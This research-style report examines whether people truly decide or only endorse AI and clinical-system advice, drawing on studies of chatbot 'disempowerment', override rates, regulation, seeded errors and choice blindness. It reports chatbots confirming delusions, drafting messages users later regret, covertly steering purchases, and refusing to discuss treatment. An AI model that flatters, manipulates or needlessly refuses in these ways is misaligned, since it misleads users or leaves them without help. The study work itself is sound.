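Doctors seem to accept more warnings from systems that learn from past prescriptions. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* followed one such system, MedGuard, in live use. MedGuard raised an alert for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, or about 10,000, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. Each time they accepted one, they either corrected the prescription or added a missing diagnosis to the record. Adding a diagnosis that explains the drug improves the record but leaves the treatment the same, so the acceptance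 rate doesn't show how many treatments changed.

Few studies of clinical AI report how often clinicians override its advice. Only four of the 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* did, with override rates from 12% to 38%. These rates are lower than those for the older medication alerts, which could mean that the AI's advice was better or that clinicians deferred to it more.

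Overriding an AI system's advice isn't necessarily a sign of skill either. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study with test images, clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI system's in 499 cases. They rejected the system's advice in 104 of these, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of the 104. In a clinic, where the correct diagnoses aren't known in advance, this 21% override rate might have looked like good independent judgment.

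More detailed records help a little. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tracked the AI system's first and final assessments of each visit, and compared how often they were red for clinicians with and without the tool. If a red warning is gone by the end of a visit, the clinician probably responded to it, but may have done so by rewording the notes, much as a doctor can satisfy MedGuard by adding a diagnosis.

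Good results for patients also don't show whether doctors weighed the AI's advice or only agreed with it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found that German radiologists who chose to use AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. This is a good reason to use the software, although part of the gap may exist because radiologists chose when to use it. But the radiologists would have had equally good results if they had followed sound advice without thinking about it.

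### 1.5 million chatbot conversations

A conversation contains more evidence than a click, because people sometimes explain what they want and why. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. The conversations took place in one week of December 2025. The researchers looked for three ways in which a chatbot could "disempower" a user:

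| | No sign of it | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | It confirms delusions or makes things up |
| Value judgement distortion | It helps users work out what they value | Users routinely leave moral judgements to it |
| Action distortion | It helps users clarify their goals, and they stay in charge | Users hand over many decisions in many areas of life |

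A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and explains the illness. The doctor could easily override what the patient wants, but has done so only if the treatment doesn't fit the patient's interests. They don't treat deference as harmful in itself. The four-step account of shared decision-making similarly allows a patient to leave the final choice to the doctor.

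To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software development.

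Action distortion is closest to endorsement. Users asked things like "what should I do", received a complete plan or a message ready to send, and replied "perfect", seldom objecting. In 0.018% of all conversations, there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it. One example of how users expressed this regret is "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had adopted a false belief were more common, at 0.048%. Both figures are probably too low, because few people go back to a chatbot to say they regret its advice.

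### How far to trust the ratings

Sharma and colleagues compared Claude's ratings with people's, and over 95% were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation that people had rated none, mild or moderate.

Estimates of rare events are also very sensitive to false alarms. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors alone would make up 0.05% of all conversations, about two-thirds of the 0.076% reported for reality distortion. The first filter also missed slightly over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which would lower the estimates. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. The difference between topics is more believable, since errors would have to vary greatly between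 topics to make similar rates appear as 8% and less than 1%.

The study also covers only one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it misses whatever the person read or discussed elsewhere, as a recording of a single consultation would.

### Users liked these conversations

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs up more often than average.

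Patients also give high marks to consultations that observers score low, but their ratings barely correlate with observers' scores. The chatbot ratings are more troubling because they were higher for the conversations that would worry a careful observer. People like getting a confident answer, and a question about their values can feel like an evasion.

However, only some users give ratings, each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Conversations about personal matters might also get better ratings than failed attempts to fix a program, but Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern across all topics.

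Users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief gave more thumbs up than average. Those who showed signs of having acted against their values gave far fewer, but this is partly circular, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs. People can evidently report a bad decision once they recognize it.

These ratings could affect how chatbots develop, because companies use human feedback to train them. They often train a *preference model* to predict which of several answers people would like best, then reward the chatbot for answers that the model rates highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over. Choosing the answers it rated highest made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. So this preference model didn't favor such replies the way users seemed to, but it did little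 to prevent them.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the topics where it was already highest. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The chatbot, the people who rate it, or their willingness to discuss personal problems with it may have changed.

### Scoring a chatbot like a doctor

A chatbot that never takes over a decision is not necessarily helping anyone to make it. OPTION-5 makes the difference clear, because a rater can apply its items to a chatbot as well as to a urologist. Suppose Mr de Vries asks a chatbot whether to have his tumour removed:

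| The chatbot's reply | Disempowerment potential | OPTION-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Have the operation. It's the safest choice." | Probably some | Close to 0 |
| "I can't advise you on that. Please ask your doctor." | None | Close to 0 |
| It explains surgery, ablation and monitoring, asks which risk worries him more, and relates the options to his answer | None or mild | High |

Sharma and colleagues counted refusal as one way for a chatbot to avoid disempowering the user when they tested the preference model. This makes sense for detecting harm, but a company that aimed only to lower the rate of disempowerment could use a chatbot that refuses to discuss treatment. Such a refusal scores as badly on OPTION-5 as a bare recommendation.

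Even a high OPTION-5 score would not prove that Mr de Vries had decided rather than only agreed. A chatbot can produce the phrases that raise the score even more easily than a doctor can.

### Patients who use chatbots for weeks

For *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients with various conditions to keep a four-week diary of how they used language models, then interviewed them. Besides asking for advice on what to do, the patients used the models to explain medical jargon, prepare for talks with their doctors, and look for comfort. One patient with a perforated eardrum used a model differently at different stages of the illness.

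Cao and colleagues found that patients also used the models to negotiate treatment decisions with their doctors, and concluded that this shifted some of the power towards patients. For example, a patient who learns from a chatbot that small kidney tumours can be monitored may ask about it when seeing a urologist who would otherwise have booked the operation. The chatbot then works rather like a decision aid, and the patient is less likely to just agree to what the doctor recommends.

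The same patient may still have endorsed what the *chatbot* recommended. If Mr de Vries arrives with a firm wish for monitoring because a chatbot told him it was best, he would look unusually independent in a recording of the consultation. A researcher would need records of both the chat and the consultation to find out where his preference came from.

Diaries can connect the two, but they contain only what patients notice and choose to write down. These patients had agreed to record their use every day, and the researchers had told them beforehand that the models do not replace professional care. Both may have made them more careful than most patients. A study of 25 people can show different ways of using a chatbot, but not how common each one is.

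### What regulators look for

Regulators face the same problem when a company says that a person, not a computer, made a decision. New rules on automated decisions took effect in the UK on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). They treat a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and companies that make important decisions about people this way must provide certain safeguards.

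The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, explains what "meaningful" requires in draft guidance published for consultation in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- review the decision before it takes effect
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system and its limits
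- take the relevant information into account

This applies to every decision, so checking a sample is not enough, and the company should keep a record of what the person did. Signing 50 denials in ten seconds would clearly fail. But the rules might not cover a system like PxDx, because the ICO doesn't count automatically applying a simple rule that people set as a decision by the system.

*Meaningful human involvement*, an ICO report on employers who use software to score job applicants, gives the ICO's most concrete signs of rubber-stamping. Most employers said their managers made the decisions, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants. In the ICO's example, a manager reads the applications marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated,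 even though a person clicked the button.

Average decision times would not show this. Suppose the manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 green applications and three seconds on each of 80 red ones. The average is about two minutes, which seems reasonable, but 80 applicants got almost no attention. A regulator would have to look at the times for each score separately, or check which applications the manager opened.

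Agreement with the software can be a warning sign too. Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, describes earlier ICO advice that companies should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because agreement alone reveals little about whether a reviewer assessed the output.

The EU's AI Act is less specific about what to observe. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. As quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. These are all abilities, and an insurer's doctor could have all of them and still approve 300,000 denials without reading them.

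*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act's duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce and falls on the companies that provide AI systems, although the workplace can also cause the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it doesn't control how many cases a doctor must get through in a given time.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives December 2027 as the start date for one group of high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the detailed technical standards that companies could use to show they comply were late. By October, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

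Both sets of rules are about people who review decisions that affect someone else. Mr de Vries is asking a chatbot about his own tumour, and he already has full authority to ignore its advice. Only two of the ICO's five criteria would help to tell whether he had decided. These are whether he reviewed the recommendation before acting on it and whether he considered the relevant information, including his own fears.

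## Tests that separate deciding from agreeing

Suppose Mr de Vries asks a chatbot about his kidney tumour, the chatbot recommends surgery, and he books the operation. To conclude that he decided, a researcher would need evidence that:

- he knew he had a choice
- he understood the options
- he brought his own values to them
- he would have chosen differently if the advice had been bad or his values had been different.

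His words and actions can be evidence for the first three. The last concerns situations that never arose, so no record of his choice can settle it. Researchers can test it only by giving one person many pieces of advice, some of them bad, or by giving different advice to many similar people.

Tests should count people who knowingly delegate as a separate group. Suppose Mr de Vries knows his options, tells the chatbot what he fears and lets it choose. He will follow bad advice as well as good, but if his values were different, the chatbot would probably have recommended something else. He seems to have decided to delegate, provided he did so before he saw the recommendation. Someone who says only afterwards "I left it to the AI" may never have noticed that there was a decision to make.

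People who use an AI system for advice don't necessarily want to delegate to it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people which of three AI advisors they would use for various imagined tasks. They answered "none" 12% of the time when the advisor would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf.

### Scoring both sides of the conversation

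OPTION-5 covers only what the adviser does, so each item needs a counterpart for the person:

| OPTION-5 item | What the AI system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There is a decision to make | Says that there is more than one reasonable option | Names an alternative or asks about one |
| 2. Support in thinking it over | Helps to compare the options and leaves time for it | Asks follow-up questions or comes back later |
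| 3. Information about the options | Gives benefits, harms and how likely they are, and checks understanding | Explains in their own words how the options differ |
| 4. Drawing out preferences | Asks what worries or appeals to the person | Mentions a concern or circumstance that the AI system didn't suggest |
| 5. Building preferences into the decision | Links the choice to those preferences and asks whether it got them right | Says why the option suits them, or corrects the AI system |

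Items 1, 3, 4 and 5 transfer easily to chatbots. Item 2 is harder to transfer because, in the manual by Elwyn and colleagues, the top score requires the clinician to explain that the patient won't face the decision alone. A chatbot can easily say this but won't be there after the operation, so raters should give credit only for help it provides.

Item 3 shows why the person needs a separate score. A clinician earns the points by asking, and the manual's example of exemplary effort is "In your own words, tell me what you have heard or understood." If a chatbot asks this and Mr de Vries replies that monitoring means doing nothing, the chatbot should still get its points, but he should get a 0.

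The two totals should also stay separate. If a chatbot scores 3 on every item and Mr de Vries types only "ok, thanks", the chatbot gets 75 out of 100 and he gets 0. An average of 37.5 would suggest a mediocre shared decision, when the chatbot did fairly well and nobody knows what he thought.

People can raise their own score by repeating what they read. If the chatbot writes that many patients fear living with an untreated tumour and a patient answers "yes, that's me", he may mean it or may be taking the easiest way to continue. The score can also be too low, because he may have talked through the decision with his wife. Raters could combine several chats about one decision, as they can with visits, but they would still have to ask him about conversations elsewhere.

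Language models could do much of the scoring cheaply, but in work by Selvaraj and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores matched human scores less closely than two human raters' scores matched each other. Nobody has tested how well raters would agree when scoring the person's side.

### A choice recorded before the advice

Recording a first answer before the advice is also useful for preference-sensitive decisions, especially if people add their main reason and how sure they are. They should answer after learning about the options. If Mr de Vries answers before he has heard of monitoring, a later change of mind may only mean that he has since learned about it.

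*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study, had military cadets rate a moral decision on a five-point scale before and after an advisor recommended the course that would minimize deaths. The median rating moved from 2 to 3, towards the advice, with no clear difference between robot and human advisors. The final ratings alone would not have revealed this shift. But people also change their answers when they reconsider, so a study like this needs a group that answers twice without advice.

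Mr de Vries can change his mind and still be deciding for himself. The chatbot may have pointed out that monitoring means regular scans, and he may hate hospitals. If he can name what changed his mind and it fits the reason he wrote down earlier, he probably weighed the advice. Endorsement is more likely if his earlier reason still favours the option he abandoned.

The test is easy to defeat. People in a hurry can type anything to get to the advice, and those who want to seem consistent may stick to a first answer they no longer believe. Mr de Vries may also have asked another chatbot the night before, in which case he was already agreeing with AI advice when he gave his "own" first choice.

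### Errors planted on purpose

Airports have long used *seeded errors*, or something very similar. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. A security officer who sees the threat should press a button. The software then reveals that the threat was artificial and records a hit. If the officer lets the bag through, the software records a miss.

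Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who caught more artificial threats also caught more real items, with the odds of passing a covert test nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation in the hit rate. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure real vigilance, though the officers found only 79% of the real items and did better on the artificial ones. A doctor who catches 90% of planted errors will therefore probably catch less than 90% of the errors an AI system makes itself.

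Estimating how often one person rejects wrong AI answers requires testing them on many wrong answers. Dr Brown, the invented doctor from the earlier example, rejected 14 of 20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. This distinguishes Dr Brown from Dr Clark, who rejected 2 of 20 (3% to 30%), but not from a colleague who rejected 11 of 20. If Dr Brown had rejected 70 of 100, the interval would narrow to 60% to 78%.

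Buser and colleagues likewise found that about 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7 if the images were hard enough. For decisions with consequences for the officer, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. The software altered 2.9% of bags, and at that rate a doctor would have to receive about 3,450 pieces of advice to see 100 planted errors. Mr de Vries will choose a treatment for his tumour only once, so for patients the test can only measure groups, with one planted error per person.

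People can also learn to recognize the fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 images. The officers judged 34% to have visible flaws or to show an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. A planted medical error should therefore resemble the mistakes the AI system makes, because a grossly wrong drug dose would mostly test whether the doctor was paying attention at all.

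Immediate feedback can also falsely reassure people. An officer who suspects a bag and learns that the threat isn't artificial may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Similarly, a doctor who questions advice and reads "this was not a planted error" could wrongly assume that the advice is correct.

Researchers also need to count how often people reject good advice, which the airport data did not allow. They should find out whether people catch errors without being told to look, because a patient who finds an error only on request would probably miss it at home. The procedure in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) is to establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy, introduce one known error, and then test with and without an explicit request to check for errors.

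### Reasons for choices people never made

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people who oversee AI systems document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Experiments on *choice blindness* suggest that such reasons are weak evidence that a person made the decision rather than only agreed to it.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 cases (13%). Including swaps they mentioned only later, they detected no more than 26%.

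Most people explained the choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people cited a feature that only the swapped face had. According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, other researchers have since found the effect for consumer products, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

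In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues argue that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. They ran a computer version with 64 people and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants identified 135 (66%) of the 206 swaps they had not clearly reported at the time. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, as pupils do when something is surprising. Some participants had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

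The objection is much stronger for some pictures than for others. People later identified 83% of the unreported swaps of colour photographs but only 29% of the unreported swaps of faces, the type of picture Johansson and colleagues had used. Some of the 29% must be lucky guesses, since people also said that about 9% of the unswapped face pairs had been swapped.

Either way, the explanations remain poor evidence. Ten people in the colour photograph experiment never objected to a swap, and eight of them said they had made up reasons for a picture they knew they hadn't chosen. Similarly, a patient could go along with a recommendation and give a sensible reason for it when the doctor asks.

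Choice blindness experiments probably exaggerate the problem for serious decisions. Grassi and colleagues cite studies in which people noticed most swaps when they had strong opinions or the questions were about their own conduct. Mr de Vries would surely notice if he chose monitoring and was given surgery, but he might not notice if a chatbot's summary said he cared most about avoiding an operation when he had said something slightly different.

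As a test, researchers could alter one stated preference in the summary and see whether the person corrects it. Some people may notice the error and say nothing, so researchers should also ask afterwards whether anything in the summary was wrong. A reason the person wrote down before seeing the advice is better evidence than a correction or an answer to that question, because they can't have invented it to justify the recommendation.

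### Random recommendations for choices that depend on values

Where no option is right for everyone, researchers can't plant a wrong recommendation. They can measure people's values, then choose at random which option the AI system recommends. Here is an invented result for two options, A and B:

| Percentage who choose A | A recommended | B recommended | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values favour A | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
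| Values favour B | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| **Effect of values** | **30 points** | **30 points** | |

If everybody just agreed with the recommendation, the advice effect would be 100 points and the effect of values would be zero. If everybody ignored it, the advice effect would be zero. In the invented result, both advice and values affect the choice. Assuming that nobody does the opposite of what the AI system advises, 40% of the people whose values favour A would choose A whatever it recommended, 10% would choose B whatever it recommended, and the other 50% would follow the recommendation. The experiment can't identify which people are in that 50%.

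In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) randomized advice in this way but did not measure values first. Americans read an argument by ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one life to save five, then judged such a case. Their judgements moved towards the advice. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same without it, and the judgements they thought they would have made also differed according to the advice they had read. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly recalled both the advice and its source, so it provides little evidence about people who skim.

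AI advice seems to influence people even when they notice the influence. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a chatbot that promoted a particular book changed the choices of 36% of participants. The effect held even among those who correctly guessed which book the chatbot was promoting. Asking users whether they felt steered therefore can't replace randomizing the advice.

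### How much influence is reasonable

An advice effect of 50 points is not necessarily too large. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that A suits her better, and has good reason to believe that the AI system picks the more suitable option 80% of the time. If it recommends B, the probability that A suits her better becomes

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 37%

She should switch to B. If she had been 90% sure of A, the same calculation would put her confidence in A at 69%, and she should stay with A. So unsure people should follow good advice, and advice should have a large effect on a group with many unsure people.

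In the experiment the recommendation is random, but the participants don't know that. Researchers could tell half of them that a coin toss determined it. If the advice effect fell from 50 points to 10 in that half, most of the effect came from participants' belief that the AI system had a basis for its recommendation. If it fell only to 45, people were following a recommendation they had no reason to follow.

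Arguments complicate this, because even a randomly chosen argument can be a good one. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) report that people conformed more to scripted AI answers on moral dilemmas when the answers came with short justifications. The measure is confusing because it counts closeness to a control group's answers as conformity, even though the scripted answers contradicted the control group's. Still, the safest design would show everyone the same arguments for both options first, then vary only the recommendation.

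Human doctors' influence is a useful comparison for the influence of AI advice. In *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, Scherr and colleagues found that doctors' recommendations influenced the treatment of men with prostate cancer more than the men's own preferences did. The recommendations depended mainly on age and tissue findings. An AI system with a large advice effect might therefore be no worse than usual care. The comparison has to be about the same decision, because the influence of advice varies from one decision to another. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately.

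The weakest part of this test is the measurement of values. Park and colleagues used people's answers to a standard 21-item questionnaire to work out which option each person's values favoured. They started with 200 everyday dilemmas, but only 18 passed their checks, which included whether two AI models identified the same conflicting values. It is probably no easier to tell which values conflict in most real decisions than in the original 200 dilemmas. If the questionnaire puts people in the wrong row of the table, their values will seem to matter less than they do.

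People may not want an advisor to recommend the option that matches their values, even when the match is correct. Park and colleagues found that participants most often preferred to consult the advisor that reasoned from their values but recommended the *opposite* option (40% of choices), but did not measure whether participants then followed the advice.

### Deceiving people about real decisions

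Airport officers know that the software tests them with artificial threats, and when they catch one, they inspect the bag again with the threat removed. Hospitals could copy both safeguards. Doctors would agree in advance to receive some wrong advice, and the software would correct each planted error before any order took effect.

If researchers toss a coin to decide whether a chatbot tells Mr de Vries that surgery suits him best, they deceive him about a real operation, even if surgery is a reasonable option. Explaining this afterwards can't undo the operation. Pieterse and colleagues used videos with actors partly because manipulating what doctors say in real consultations can be ethically undesirable. By contrast, little was at stake for the 50 people in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). The study swapped their choices between pieces of text and explained the deception afterwards, and none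 of them asked to withdraw their data.

Researchers can still run an experiment with real patients without deceiving them. They can randomize whether the chatbot gives its genuine recommendation or only explains the options. If patients who get the recommendation make choices that fit their values less well, the recommendation is probably displacing their own judgement. This experiment wouldn't show what patients do with bad advice.

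### One affordable protocol

The protocol below is this report's own proposal and has not been tested as a whole. It is designed to evaluate a chatbot that advises on small kidney tumours. The participants are 400 healthy older volunteers who imagine having such a tumour. For simplicity, they choose only between surgery and monitoring.

1. A week beforehand, the volunteers answer questions about what they value, such as whether they would find an operation or an untreated tumour harder to live with. The delay makes it less likely that the questions themselves influence the choice.
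2. They read balanced information, explain the options in their own words, and write down a provisional choice with a reason. They also state whether they would rather let the chatbot choose.
3. They talk to the chatbot. It recommends surgery to a random half and monitoring to the others. Separately, a random half get one false statement that contradicts what they read, for example that monitoring requires no further scans.
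4. They make a final choice and report anything that seemed wrong. The researchers then explain what was random and what was false.
5. Two raters score 60 of the conversations for both the chatbot and the person. A language model scores the rest only on items where it agrees well with the raters.

The researchers separately analyze volunteers who chose to delegate in step 2. They must identify these volunteers by their step 2 answer, because once people have seen the recommendation, they may say they delegated only to explain why they followed it.

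Paying every volunteer for 45 minutes at $12.55 an hour, the rate Park and colleagues paid, would cost about $3,800 in total. Two raters at $25 an hour would add $750 if each conversation takes 15 minutes to score. Recruitment fees and researchers' time would be extra.

If half of the volunteers have values that favour surgery, a 50-point effect of advice among them would have a margin of error of about 11 points. If 70% of the 200 people who got the false statement reported it, the confidence interval would run from 63% to 76%. The other 200 would show how often people report errors that aren't there.

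The results describe the chatbot and its users as a group, so the protocol is best used to compare two versions of the chatbot, perhaps one that recommends a treatment immediately and one that first asks what the person fears. Testing both versions would double the cost, and the difference between their advice effects would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so only a large improvement would be detectable.

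Volunteers with no tumour may think less hard than patients, or they may think more clearly because they are less frightened. A hospital that adopts the chatbot should therefore repeat the parts of the test that involve no deception with real patients. Mr de Vries would explain the options in his own words and write down his provisional choice and his reason for it before seeing the chatbot's recommendation.
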